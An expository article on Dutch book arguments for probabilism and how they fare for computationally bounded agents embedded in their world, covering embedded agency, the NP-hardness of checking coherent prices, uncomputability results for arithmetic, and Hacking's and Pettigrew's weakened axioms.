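# Coherence and rationality for agents with limited computation inside the world they model

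## What the Dutch book argument demands and what it assumes

A Dutch book argument is an argument from betting that a rational agent's degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability. If they break those laws, a bookmaker with no inside knowledge can offer the agent a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair to the agent but together lose it money however things turn out. Frank Ramsey mentioned the idea in passing in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", and Bruno de Finetti developed it in 1937. In *Dutch Book Arguments*, Alan Hájek ranks the argument as the best-known defence of probabilism, the view that rational degrees of belief are probabilities.

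The Dutch book argument assumes an ideal agent that recognizes every logical consequence of what it knows and is separate from the events it bets on. People and machines meet neither condition, and how much of the argument still applies to them is disputed.

### Credences as prices

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. In Dutch book arguments, an agent's credence in a proposition is the price it considers fair for a ticket that pays 1 if the proposition is true and nothing otherwise. For example, an agent with credence 0.6 in rain tomorrow is equally willing to buy or sell a ticket on rain at 0.6. More generally, an agent with credence q values a ticket that pays S if the proposition is true at qS.

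Suppose the agent also has credence 0.6 in no rain. The opponent who chooses the bets, usually called a bookie, sells the agent one ticket on rain and one on no rain.

| Weather | Ticket on rain pays | Ticket on no rain pays | Agent paid | Net |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rain | 1 | 0 | 1.20 | −0.20 |
| No rain | 0 | 1 | 1.20 | −0.20 |

The bookie needs no opinion about the weather. If both credences had been 0.4, the bookie would have bought the two tickets instead, and the agent would have taken in 0.80 and paid out 1. The agent avoids a sure loss in both directions only when the two prices sum to 1. The supplement on Dutch book arguments in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses credences of 0.51 and 0.51, so the agent pays 1.02 for tickets certain to return exactly 1. The classical argument puts that agent in the same class as one with credences of 0.9 and 0.9, regardless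 of the size of the error.

### The theorem and its converse

Three axioms govern credences in the finite case:

1. No credence is below 0.
2. A tautology, such as "it will rain or it will not", has credence 1.
3. If two claims cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of their separate credences.

Credences that satisfy the axioms are coherent. De Finetti proved that prices which break any of the axioms allow a Dutch book, and his proof shows how to build one in each case. An agent with a credence of −0.1 would pay somebody 0.1 to take a ticket that can never cost its holder anything. If the agent prices a tautology at 0.9, the bookie buys the ticket at that price and is certain to collect 1. An agent breaks the third axiom if it has credence 0.2 that a die will show one, 0.2 that it will show two, and 0.5 that it will show one or two. The bookie sells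 it the combined ticket for 0.5 and buys the two separate tickets from it for 0.4 in total. The agent loses 0.1 however the die lands, because if it collects 1 on the combined ticket, it owes 1 on one of the separate tickets.

De Finetti treated conditional credences in the same way, using a bet on A that is refunded if B is false. An agent that prices this bet at anything other than P(A and B) divided by P(B) can also be Dutch-booked.

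So far this gives no reason to obey the axioms, because agents who obey them might also be open to a Dutch book. Hájek compares this to a rule whose breakers all eventually die, which is no reason to keep the rule if those who keep it die too. In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse theorem, that no Dutch book exists at prices that obey the axioms. A short proof weights each possible outcome by the agent's credence in it. If the credences are coherent, the weights are never negative, they sum to 1, and the price of each ticket equals the weighted average of what it pays. The weighted average gain from any finite set of bets at those prices is therefore zero, which would be impossible if the agent lost money in every outcome.

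### From an open flank to a fault in reasoning

Both theorems are mathematics, and Hájek does not dispute them. In his reconstruction, the argument needs three more premises to conclude that incoherent agents are irrational: that an agent's credences match its betting prices, that the agent is exposed to a loss whatever happens if a Dutch book can be made against those prices, and that an agent exposed to such a loss is irrational.

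Critics have challenged all three. An incoherent agent can refuse to bet, or may live where there are no clever bookies. A bookie could take the other side of every bet in a Dutch book and give the agent a sure gain, which Hájek called a "Czech book". The possibility of a sure gain looks as good a reason for incoherence as the possibility of a sure loss is for coherence. Hájek repairs the argument by letting agents accept favourable bets as well as exactly fair ones. David Christensen objected that a practical penalty is the wrong kind of evidence. If a police force tortured people for violating the probability axioms, violating them would be unwise, but the torture would not make doing so a mistake about the world.

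The usual answer is that the lost money is a symptom of inconsistent valuation. Ramsey wrote that the choices of someone with incoherent beliefs would depend on how the options were presented. The agent in the rain example values the two tickets at 1.20 in total when it prices them separately, but at 1 when it notices that the pair is certain to pay 1. It has put two values on the same thing, even if no bookie ever offers it a bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* reaches a similar conclusion. Given suitable links between an agent's credences and how it values options, incoherence is a defect in how it evaluates bets. Whether the defect is irrational is a further question, and the entry expresses the most doubt about cases where the agent fails to grasp a complicated logical truth.

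That doubt seems right. In the rain example, the agent has everything it needs to find the mistake. The diagnosis of a divided mind is much less convincing when the agent would need a century of calculation to see that two options are the same.

### The first assumption: every consequence, at no cost

A logically omniscient agent is certain of every logical truth and of every consequence of what it knows. Hájek states explicitly that the Dutch book argument's standard of rationality is an ideal for such agents, not for humans.

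The second and third axioms introduce the assumption. In its narrowest form, the second covers the tautologies of propositional logic, but some writers extend it to all logical truths and others to all necessary truths. The third requires an agent to know which claims exclude one another before it can add their credences. Together the axioms imply that an agent must be at least as confident of a claim as of anything that entails it. If the second axiom covers all logical truths, an agent certain of the axioms of arithmetic must be certain of every theorem that follows from them, including those that nobody has proved.

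Using the narrow version of the second axiom to avoid the trouble puts the converse theorem at risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry shows this with the sentence "if b has F, then something has F". This sentence is a logical truth but not a propositional tautology, so an agent can doubt it, satisfy all three axioms, and still be certain to lose by betting against it.

Changing the meaning of "sure loss" raises a different difficulty. If a sure loss is one that the agent could foresee, an agent that puts some credence in a contradiction it has not recognised breaks the axioms without facing a sure loss, and the original theorem fails. If a sure loss is instead one that occurs in every logically possible case, the theorem holds, but there may be nobody who can find the Dutch book, because no general procedure can decide whether a sentence is a logical truth.

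By convention, the bookie knows no more than the agent about contingent matters (facts that could have been otherwise), so the loss is the agent's own fault. But the bookie may still know more mathematics. This makes no difference if the agent is logically omniscient and already knows all of it, but a bookie who has merely calculated for longer can inflict a loss that counts as sure on any other agent.

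The resulting advice can be odd, as a case from the encyclopedia entry shows. An agent has to post a price for a bet on a sentence that it knows is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, but it has no idea which. If it posts 0.5, someone who knows the answer can take half the stake from it for certain. If it posts 0 or 1, it might guess correctly and lose nothing. An agent that aimed only to avoid sure losses would therefore have to guess 0 or 1, even though 0.5 reflects its evidence.

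Leonard Savage, the American statistician who built one of the standard theories of personal probability, raised the problem against his own theory in 1967. He observed that a person who had to risk money on a remote digit of pi would have to compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

An agent that has never worked out the digit might sensibly give each of the ten possible values a credence of 0.1. These credences sum to 1 and look coherent, but the digit follows from the definition of pi, so the theory requires a credence of 1 in the true value and 0 in the other nine. A bookie who has computed the digit can buy the ticket on it from the agent for 0.1 and collect 1, then sell the agent the other nine tickets for 0.9 in total and pay out nothing. The agent loses 1.80 in every logically possible world.

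Savage asked whether the theory could account for the effort of thinking, "or would that entail paradox?" A paradox could arise when an agent decides whether to compute. Weighing the effort of a calculation against its benefit is itself a calculation that takes effort, so an agent that tried to account for all its effort would first have to decide whether the weighing was worth doing, and so on. The philosopher Ian Hacking called the problem "entirely general". It arises for anything that follows from what a person already knows, in mathematics or any other subject. His answer was to loosen the axioms to fit what a person actually knows.

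### The second assumption: bets that the bettor does not disturb

In the table for the rain bets, the rows are the same whatever the agent believes or buys, and pricing a bet on rain does not make rain more likely. The classical argument requires this independence for every claim on which the agent prices a ticket, but it can fail in simple cases.

Suppose a ticket pays 1 if the agent buys no tickets today. An agent that seldom bets may have credence 0.95 that it will buy none, but the ticket is worthless to it because buying the ticket makes the claim false. Its credence therefore differs from its fair price, even though it isn't confused about probability. Hájek counts this among the general failures of the link between credence and fair price, which occur when the agent sees a correlation between a claim and the bet's price, its stake, or the mere fact that the bet is placed.

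Placing one bet can also change the value of another. A Dutch book usually contains several bets, and the argument adds up the values that the agent puts on each one separately. Hájek imagines being confident that Labour will win the election and that his wife is in a good mood, while knowing that she hates him to bet on politics. Each bet is attractive alone, but placing the first makes the second worse, so the pair is worth less than the sum of their separate values. Applying the argument only to claims that betting doesn't affect would exclude such cases, but Hájek points out that it would also make the theorem false as stated, because an agent whose only incoherent credences concern the excluded claims would not be open to a Dutch book.

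These cases matter little to someone betting on dice or the weather, and a sensible bookie avoids them. They are harder to avoid when much of what an agent has to reason about is its own beliefs and actions.

### Agents inside the world they model

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes this situation with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees the screen, presses the buttons, and can hold the whole game in his mind, so his only uncertainty is about which game he is playing. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to affect, so her decisions are facts about that environment like any others.

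Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant wrote the survey at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the theory of artificial agents. They define an embedded agent by four features: it has no well-defined input and output channels, it is smaller than its environment, it can reason about and improve itself, and it is made of the same kind of parts as its environment. Most formal theories of rationality describe Alexei. Demski and Garrabrant's example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner. AIXI weighs every computable environment but cannot itself be computed, so it could not exist in any of them.

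An agent smaller than the world it models cannot be logically omniscient. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, a companion piece to the survey, describes an agent that knows the true physics of its universe and the exact starting conditions. In one sense this agent has no empirical uncertainty, but it can work out the consequences only very roughly, so it remains unsure of nearly everything it cares about. This is logical uncertainty, which Savage's bettor also has, but here it extends to ordinary facts such as whether it will rain. Someone who has worked out consequences that the agent has not can make a Dutch book against it.

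More memory would not fix this. A complete model of a world that contains the agent has to include a complete model of the agent, which would be as large as the agent and leave no room for the rest of the world. So the agent has to leave things out, and every detailed hypothesis it can store is strictly false. Its prices can still be coherent, since false hypotheses can have good probabilities, but the agent cannot check those prices against everything that follows from a full description of the world.

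The second assumption fails because the agent's beliefs are part of the world. MIRI gives the example of someone trying to map the final route of an unfinished road when the builders will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong. No map would be accurate. Credences are physical states of the agent, and other things can respond to them in the same way.

Other agents can also predict an embedded agent, because it consists of ordinary parts that they can examine or copy. A world much larger than the agent has room for duplicates of it and for reliable forecasters of its behaviour. A bet's payoff may then depend on what a forecaster expected the agent to choose, as in Newcomb's problem, the standard decision-theory puzzle of this type. Such dependence on the agent's predicted choice violates the second assumption.

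An embedded agent would still have a problem if it met the first assumption. If the agent is a deterministic program, its next action follows logically from its code. An agent that knew its code and saw every consequence would know what it was about to do, and would assign credence 0 to every other action. Demski and Garrabrant show that such an agent cannot value its options in the usual way, by the probability of an outcome B given an action A. For every action it knows it will not take, P(A and B) divided by P(A) is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined, so the agent has no value for that action to compare with the others.

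## How much computation coherence requires

How hard it is for an agent to check or generate coherent prices depends on the language of the claims. If the agent prices finitely many claims built with "and", "or" and "not", an algorithm can always check whether the prices are coherent, though it may take impractically long. No algorithm can generate coherent prices for the sentences of arithmetic if every theorem must have a price of 1.

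### Checking a finite list of prices

In an example from Marcelo Finger and Glauber De Bona's *Probabilistic Satisfiability* (2011), three friends often go to a bar. At least two of them are there every night, but each claims to go on only 60 per cent of nights. The three claims can't all be true, because they imply an average attendance of 1.8, which is below the minimum of two.

An agent that believed the whole story would be open to a Dutch book. It would set a price of 0.6 for a ticket on each of the three friends being there, and a price of 1 for a ticket on each pair, which wins if at least one of the two is there. The bookie buys the three attendance tickets from the agent and sells it the three pair tickets.

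| Friends present | Agent's net on attendance tickets | Agent's net on pair tickets | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | +1.80 | −3 | −1.20 |
| 1 | +0.80 | −1 | −0.20 |
| 2 | −0.20 | 0 | −0.20 |
| 3 | −1.20 | 0 | −1.20 |

Four rows are enough here only because the friends are interchangeable. In general there is one row for each truth assignment, which is a way of making every atomic sentence true or false. With n atomic sentences there are 2ⁿ truth assignments, which is more than 10³⁰ when n is 100. The prices are coherent exactly when the truth assignments can be given nonnegative weights that sum to 1, such that the price of each formula equals the total weight of the assignments that make it true. Deciding whether such weights exist is called probabilistic satisfiability. Finger and De Bona trace the problem to George Boole's work of 1854. Nils Nilsson reintroduced it to computer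 scientists in 1986.

### Why the check is hard

Two years later, in *Probabilistic Satisfiability*, Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988) proved that the problem is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast algorithm for it would yield one for every other problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved it.

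Probabilistic satisfiability is in NP, even though a full list of weights has 2ⁿ entries. If the prices of m tickets are coherent, weights on at most m + 1 truth assignments are enough to produce them. To prove that 100 prices are coherent, it is enough to write down at most 101 truth assignments and their weights.

Checking whether prices are coherent is NP-hard because it includes ordinary satisfiability, the original NP-complete problem, as a special case. If every price is 1, the prices are coherent exactly when some single truth assignment makes all the formulas true. Georgakopoulos and colleagues also proved that the problem stays NP-complete when each formula joins at most two atomic sentences or their negations with "or", even though ordinary satisfiability for such formulas can be solved in polynomial time.

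Their proof uses the problem of colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. For each point, an agent prices "this point is red", "this point is green" and "this point is blue" at 1/3 each. It assigns a price of 1 to the claims that no point has two colours and that no two joined points share a colour. If such a colouring exists, the agent can put weight 1/3 on it and 1/3 on each of the two colourings obtained by rotating its colours, so its prices are coherent. If the prices are coherent, any truth assignment with positive weight must satisfy all the claims priced at 1. It must also give each point exactly one colour, since the three prices sum to 1 and no point can have two colours, so it describes a colouring of the required kind. A bookie therefore has to know that the network has no such colouring before exploiting this agent.

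The bookie faces the same difficulty in checking a candidate Dutch book. The book is short to write down, because it is only a stake for each ticket, but it must lose the agent money in every truth assignment. Checking this means finding the assignment in which the agent does best. Georgakopoulos and colleagues show that this is a weighted version of satisfiability, which is also NP-hard in general. An incoherent agent can therefore be safe from a bookie with no more computing power than it has.

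### What worst-case hardness leaves open

NP-completeness concerns the hardest inputs to a problem, and many lists of prices are easy to check. Finger and De Bona generated random problems with 150 atomic sentences, 12 of which had prices strictly between 0 and 1, and varied the number of three-part clauses the agent was certain of. Nearly all the problems with few clauses were coherent, and nearly none with many clauses were. The slow cases clustered around the transition, at about 3.9 clauses per atomic sentence. Away from it, their program took 0.76 seconds to confirm that a problem with 400 atomic sentences and 50 such prices was coherent. An incoherent problem with 200 atomic sentences and 100 such prices took 29.4 seconds. However, random problems are weak evidence about the prices a real agent would hold, and a bookie who can choose the claims has no reason to choose them at random.

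Restricting how claims are linked helps more reliably. Georgakopoulos and colleagues gave a fast algorithm for two-part clauses whose atomic sentences are linked in a tree, with no loops. *Gateways to Tractability for Satisfiability in Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (Ganian, Gründel and Wietheger, 2025) extended this to networks that are only roughly tree-like, as measured by treewidth, which is low when links form few tangled loops. If the claims are true-or-false and the treewidth is below a fixed bound, the time to check linear constraints on probabilities grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Under standard assumptions, the result does not extend to constraints that multiply probabilities, which an agent needs to say that two claims are independent without fixing their probabilities. With products, the general problem becomes as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial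 equations and inequalities has a solution in the real numbers.

Checking whether prices are coherent is a different task from having coherent prices, and the second can be easy. Suppose an agent stores a thousand truth assignments and prices every formula at the fraction of them in which it is true. Its prices are coherent for all propositional formulas, and computing each price takes only a thousand evaluations. The difficulty returns when the prices must also fit commitments the agent already has. If it is certain of some complicated body of claims, every stored assignment has to satisfy all of them, and finding even one such assignment is again the satisfiability problem.

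### An incoherence spread over many claims

Say that two sentences differ if exactly one of them is true. Suppose an agent will pay 1 for a ticket on each of the claims "A and B differ", "B and C differ" and "A and C differ", where a ticket pays 1 if its claim is true. Any two of these claims can be true together. For example, the first two are true if A and C are true and B is false. But all three can't be true, because at least two of A, B and C must have the same truth value. If a bookie sells the agent all three tickets for 3, at most two will pay, so the agent loses at least 1.

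The triangle predates its use here. *Specker's Parable of the Over-protective Seer* (Liang, Spekkens and Wiseman, 2010) revisits a story that the mathematician Ernst Specker told in 1960, in which a seer sets his daughter's suitors a prediction task that none of them can succeed at.

A bookie who may use only two of the tickets can't be sure of a profit, because both might pay 1, and since both cost 1, every trade in them would then come out at zero. In a longer ring, a sure profit takes more tickets. Suppose 101 sentences are arranged in a circle, and the agent prices at 1 each claim that a sentence differs in truth value from the next. These claims can't all be true, because the truth value would have to flip 101 times around the circle and return to where it started, which is impossible for an odd number of flips. But any 100 of them can be true together, so the bookie can't make a sure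 profit with 100 or fewer of the tickets. Selling the agent all 101 does guarantee a profit, since together they cost 101 and pay at most 100.

This fault is large but easy to find. Anyone who thinks to alternate true and false around the circle will find it in one pass. With three colours instead of two truth values, the corresponding search is the NP-complete problem described above.

The number of tickets the bookie needs also depends on what else the agent has priced. Number the five sentences around a ring, and suppose the agent must also price "1 and 3 differ" and "1 and 4 differ". These diagonals divide the ring into three triangles. Whatever prices the agent gives them, the three tickets of at least one triangle form a Dutch book on which it loses at least 1/3. If it prices both diagonals at 1/3, every triangle yields a book on which it loses 1/3 at best and more in some cases. So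 no small book could exploit the fault in the original ring partly because the agent had not priced the diagonals.

### Bookies limited to k propositions

The payoff of a book depends only on the truth values of the propositions in it, so de Finetti's theorem applies to any group of propositions. A bookie confined to that group has a sure profit exactly when no probability distribution over the group's possible truth values produces the agent's prices. A bookie who may combine at most k propositions therefore has no sure profit if every group of k has such a distribution, a condition called local consistency. The distributions for different groups need not come from a single distribution over all the propositions. In the ring of 101 sentences, for example, every group of 100 tickets has a distribution even though the whole ring has none.

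*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026), a single-author preprint, states this correspondence and uses it to grade the coherence of language models. It also assigns a number to each level. If the bookie's stakes may total at most 1, the largest sure profit from a group is the smallest amount d such that the agent could make the group coherent without shifting any price by more than d. For the triangle this is 1/3, since prices of 2/3 on each ticket would be coherent. For the ring of 101 it is 1/101, under one per cent of the stakes.

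Dragonevskiy acknowledges that the underlying mathematics is older. Hanif Sherali and Warren Adams developed hierarchies of local conditions for optimisation problems in 1990, and Itamar Pitowsky studied the geometry of coherent prices in 1991. Dragonevskiy claims as new only the correspondence between bookies and levels of local consistency.

For a fixed k the check takes polynomial time, but it can still be slow, because a thousand propositions contain about 166 million groups of three and about 2.6 × 10²³ groups of ten. Passing the check at a fixed k also does not guarantee coherence in general. *A Polynomial-time Fragment of Epistemic Probabilistic Argumentation (Technical Report)* (2018) proves that, even for an agent that prices combinations of two or more sentences, no polynomial-size list of linear checks can ensure that the prices fit a probability distribution, unless fast algorithms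 exist for all of NP.

The hardness results support the conclusion that a bounded agent has no general and efficient way to verify its full coherence or to reach it from commitments it already holds. Dragonevskiy goes too far in concluding that any bounded agent "can only be coherent up to some level of the hierarchy", because the agent with a thousand stored truth assignments is bounded and is coherent at every level.

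### No computable prices for arithmetic

Storing truth assignments works for propositional logic because a computer can evaluate any formula under any of them. No similar method works for arithmetic. Assume that Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, is consistent. Suppose an agent assigns a price to every sentence of arithmetic, with each theorem priced at 1 and the prices of each sentence and its negation summing to 1. Suppose also that the prices are computable, meaning that an algorithm can approximate any of them to any requested accuracy.

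We can now approximate each price to within 1/4, accepting the sentence if the result is above 1/2 and rejecting it otherwise. A provable sentence has price 1, so this procedure accepts it. A refutable sentence has a provable negation, so its price is 0 and the procedure rejects it. The procedure always gives an answer, and it separates the provable sentences from the refutable ones.

No procedure can halt on every sentence, accept all those that Peano arithmetic proves, and reject all those it refutes. A standard technique of Kurt Gödel's produces a sentence D that Peano arithmetic proves equivalent to "the procedure rejects D". Peano arithmetic can also prove the outcome of any finite computation. If the procedure rejects D, Peano arithmetic proves that it does and therefore proves D, so the procedure should have accepted D. If the procedure accepts D, Peano arithmetic proves that too and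 therefore refutes D, so the procedure should have rejected D. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so the computable prices cannot exist.

The proof uses only the constraints that coherence places on the probabilities of theorems and negations. Relaxing the requirement of certainty slightly would not avoid the result. If the agent gave every theorem a probability above 0.6 and every refutable sentence a probability below 0.4, a good enough approximation of those probabilities would still separate the two.

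Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, work out how far from computable such prices must be. Hilary Putnam wanted an inductive logic whose language was rich enough for science and whose probabilities a machine could use. Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir's well-known 1982 framework gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic, provable or not. Mercier and colleagues show that no formula of arithmetic can even define these probabilities, so no algorithm can compute them. Such a formula would also define arithmetical truth, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible.

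Requiring certainty only of theorems does not solve this if the agent also obeys Gaifman's condition. Under that condition, the probability that some number has property F is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that some number up to n has it. Suppose F can be checked by calculation and no number has it. Peano arithmetic refutes each claim about numbers up to n, so each has probability 0, and the general claim must also have probability 0, even if no proof refutes it. Repeating this step for more complicated sentences gives every true sentence probability 1 and every false one probability 0.

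Without the condition, an algorithm can compute coherent prices in the limit. One construction goes through all the sentences in order and accepts each one unless the axioms and the sentences already accepted refute it, in which case it accepts the negation. Accepted sentences get price 1 and the others get 0. An algorithm can assume that no refutation exists until it finds one, then revise, and its answer for each sentence eventually settles. Averaging several such assignments, built from different empirical assumptions, gives prices between 0 and 1 that respond to evidence.

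Mercier and colleagues prove that this cannot be improved to computable prices, or even to prices that an algorithm approaches steadily from below. The second result follows from the first because a rising lower bound on the price of a sentence's negation gives a falling upper bound on the price of the sentence. With bounds converging from both sides, an algorithm could compute the price to any precision.

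They find computability in the limit "wholly unsatisfying" because the agent never learns how close its current answer is. This objection is fair for prices meant as a fixed starting point for inquiry, but it is weaker against an agent that expects to revise its prices as it computes. Logical induction later avoids the impossibility by allowing such revision. They suggest requiring less certainty to begin with. An agent that has learned A and that A implies B should be certain of B, but it need not be certain of implications it has never worked out.

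## Weakening the axioms to fit what the agent knows

A first-year logic student has just learned truth tables and writes down the formula ((p → q) → p) → p, known as Peirce's law. It is a tautology, but it seems reasonable for the student to be less than certain of it until they have worked through the four rows of its truth table. Under the classical axioms, this uncertainty is incoherent. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, uses the example to argue that the axioms are too demanding. He develops a remedy Hacking proposed in 1967, which requires the agent to be certain only of what it has found out.

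### Hacking's revised axioms

A classical betting ticket pays 1 if its claim is true, even if nobody can tell, but Hacking's bets pay only once somebody finds out that the claim is true. A ticket on a remote digit of pi then works like a ticket on tomorrow's weather, because its holder must wait until somebody computes the digit.

Hacking also attaches credences to sentences, so an agent can be certain of "7 is prime" and give "1,000,003 is prime" a credence of 0.1, though both are true in every possible situation. Many other theories attach credences to propositions, and some identify a proposition with the set of possible situations in which it is true. On that view, all truths of arithmetic are the same proposition, so nobody could be certain of one while doubting another.

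The change with the largest effect is to the meaning of "possible". A tautology is a sentence that cannot possibly be false, and two claims exclude one another if they cannot possibly both be true. Hacking replaces logical possibility here with personal possibility. A sentence is possible for an agent, in this sense, if the agent does not know it to be false. The axioms become:

1. No credence is below 0.
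2. If it is not possible for the agent that A is false, A has credence 1.
3. If it is not possible for the agent that A and B are both true, the credence in "A or B" equals the sum of the credences in A and in B.

Many logically impossible things are possible in this sense, even for someone who knows a lot of logic. Hacking points out that a person can know p, know that p implies q, and know how to draw the inference, yet not know q because they have never drawn it. For this person, it is still possible that q is false.

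Savage's bettor, who assigns a credence of 0.1 to each of the ten values a digit of pi could take, satisfies the revised axioms. Nine of those values are logically impossible, but the bettor doesn't know which nine.

The axioms keep their form under other readings of "possible", and Hacking listed a range of them, from "not known to be false" to "true". If only what is true counts as possible, the second axiom requires credence 1 in every truth, including truths about tomorrow's weather. On an intermediate reading, a claim is possible if it is consistent with everything the agent knows. This allows doubt about the weather but again requires logical omniscience, because a theorem's negation is not consistent with anything.

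Pettigrew argues for the weak end of this range by asking which worlds matter when one choice does worse than another. If only the actual world mattered, everybody who lost a bet would be irrational. If an option were irrational whenever some alternative was better in every metaphysically possible world, people could be irrational for not knowing that Stokely Carmichael and Kwame Ture were the same man, since no such world contains one without the other. Pettigrew argues that considering only logically possible worlds has the same fault, because a person may not have reasoned far enough to rule out that there are finitely many primes. In each case a better-informed observer can see that the choice is bad, but the agent cannot. An option is worse from the agent's own point of view only when it is worse in every world the agent has left open.

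### A bookie who knows no more than the agent

Hacking revised the Dutch book theorem to fit the new axioms. In his version, a bookie who knows no more than the agent can know that he will win if and only if the agent's credences break those axioms. To profit from the mispriced tickets on the die, for example, he only has to know that a die cannot show one and two at once, which the agent also knows.

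Two of Hacking's cases test the condition on the bookie's knowledge. In one, an agent gives heads a credence of 0.5, but the coin has two heads and the bookie has seen both sides. The bookie buys the ticket on heads from the agent for 0.5, knowing it will pay 1. Nobody would call the agent incoherent for making this trade.

In the other case, the bettor considers a ticket that pays if the fifth digit from the right in the product of the binary numbers 1011 and 1101 is 1. Before multiplying, the bettor might reasonably price it at 0.5. The product is 10001111, so the digit is 0, and a bookie who has multiplied can sell the ticket for 0.5 and never pay out. Under the classical theory, this bettor is incoherent and the bettor on the coin is merely ignorant, but both lose for the same reason, and Hacking's theorem treats them alike.

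The classical axioms don't match a notion of sure loss that counts only losses the agent could foresee. Hacking's revision also fixes this mismatch, because it weakens the axioms and the notion of sure loss together.

However, the theorem doesn't protect the agent against a bookie who starts with exactly the agent's knowledge and then spends ten minutes multiplying, because that bookie no longer satisfies its condition. It also doesn't determine whether the agent should have multiplied first, which depends on how much time and effort the multiplication would take.

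### From known sentences to open worlds

Pettigrew restates Hacking's requirement in terms of worlds. A world is any assignment of true or false to each sentence the agent prices, including assignments that logic forbids. It is personally possible if the agent has not ruled it out by experience, reasoning or any other mental activity. Pettigrew's norm, Personal Probabilism, requires that some set of weights on the personally possible worlds produce all the agent's prices. This is the condition from probabilistic satisfiability, with these worlds in place of the truth assignments. De Finetti's theorem still holds when some of the worlds are logically impossible, so the agent violates the norm exactly when some set of bets loses it money in every personally possible world.

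In Pettigrew's example, an agent prices only three sentences, A, B and C. C is the sentence "A or B", but the agent has not yet looked at how C is put together. The last column of the table applies when the agent prices A at 0.5 and B at 0.4.

| What the agent has worked out | Worlds left | Allowed price for C | With A at 0.5 and B at 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 8 | Any | 0 to 1 |
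| C is "A or B" | 4 | At least the higher of the two prices, at most their sum | 0.5 to 0.9 |
| C is "A or B", and A and B exclude one another | 3 | Exactly their sum | 0.9 |

Suppose the agent prices C at 0.3. A bookie can sell it a ticket on A for 0.5 and buy a ticket on C from it for 0.3. Once the agent has seen that C is "A or B", it is incoherent, because none of its open worlds makes A true and C false, and the bookie gains at least 0.2 in all of them. Before that, the same prices are coherent, because one of the agent's open worlds does make A true and C false, and the bookie would lose 0.8 there.

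Pettigrew derives the same norm without a bookie, from an argument about accuracy that James Joyce introduced in 1998. Under this argument, credences are irrational if some other set of credences is closer to the truth in every relevant world. One standard way to measure inaccuracy is to square the gap between each credence and the truth value (1 for true, 0 for false) and add up the squares. The table compares the agent's credences of 0.5 in A and 0.3 in C with credences of 0.4 in both.

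| World | Inaccuracy of 0.5 and 0.3 | Inaccuracy of 0.4 and 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A and C true | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| A false, C true | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| A and C false | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| A true, C false | 0.34 | 0.52 |

The alternative is more accurate in the first three worlds and less accurate in the last. An agent that has ruled out the last world can therefore see that its credences are less accurate than the alternative in every world it considers possible. If it has not ruled out that world, its credences might be more accurate. Joel Predd and colleagues proved in 2009 that, for a broad class of inaccuracy measures, the credences that escape this criticism are exactly those for which suitable weights exist, so the accuracy and betting arguments always agree. The accuracy argument also avoids Christensen's complaint about practical penalties, because being further from the truth is a fault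 in a belief even if it has no practical consequences.

According to Pettigrew, Robbie Williams had already combined Hacking's idea with the accuracy argument in 2018, for a different kind of ignorance. Williams considered an agent that knows what follows from what in each of several logics but is unsure which logic is correct. Such an agent might doubt "this patch is red or it is not" for a borderline patch, while knowing that the sentence is a classical tautology. Williams called the worlds that matter doxastic possibilities and left the term undefined. Pettigrew avoids that name because it suggests worlds that fit everything the agent believes, and some philosophers doubt that people have all-or-nothing beliefs in addition to credences. For the same reason, he does not follow Hacking in defining worlds by what the agent knows.

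### Entailments as sentences to bet on

*Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (Garber, 1983) takes up logical ignorance in response to a puzzle about science that Clark Glymour had raised. In 1915, Einstein argued for his theory of gravitation by showing that it explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had established the anomaly more than half a century earlier, so Einstein was already certain of it. When an agent becomes certain of some evidence E, its credence in a hypothesis H normally changes to the conditional probability of H given E. But if E already has credence 1, that conditional probability equals the current probability of H, so the old evidence apparently could not have raised anyone's confidence in the new theory.

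Garber thought the new information was the logical connection between the theory and the anomaly. A logically omniscient agent could not have discovered this connection, because it would have seen it as soon as it considered the theory. Garber also thought it absurd that the classical standard is stricter about logical ignorance than about ordinary ignorance. In his view, not knowing the smallest prime above a million is no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

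His solution keeps the classical axioms and changes the language. He compares a probability model to a hand-held calculator into which the user enters only the sentences relevant to the problem. If the problem concerns whether H entails E, the user enters "H entails E" as an atomic sentence, which the axioms treat as having no internal structure. An agent can then give it any credence without violating the axioms. Suppose an agent is certain of E and spreads its remaining credence as follows.

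| | H entails E | H does not entail E |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H is true | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| H is false | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The agent's credence in H is 0.30. If it learns that H entails E, only the first column remains, and its credence in H rises to 0.20/0.40 = 0.50.

If "H entails E" were completely without structure, the agent could treat it as if it meant anything at all. Garber therefore adds the condition

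P(A and B and "A entails B") = P(A and "A entails B").

This condition gives zero credence to A being true and entailing B while B is false. He proves that some credences satisfy both the condition and the axioms while giving every entailment sentence a value strictly between 0 and 1. The only exceptions are when A is a tautology and B is a contradiction, because the condition then forces the value to 0.

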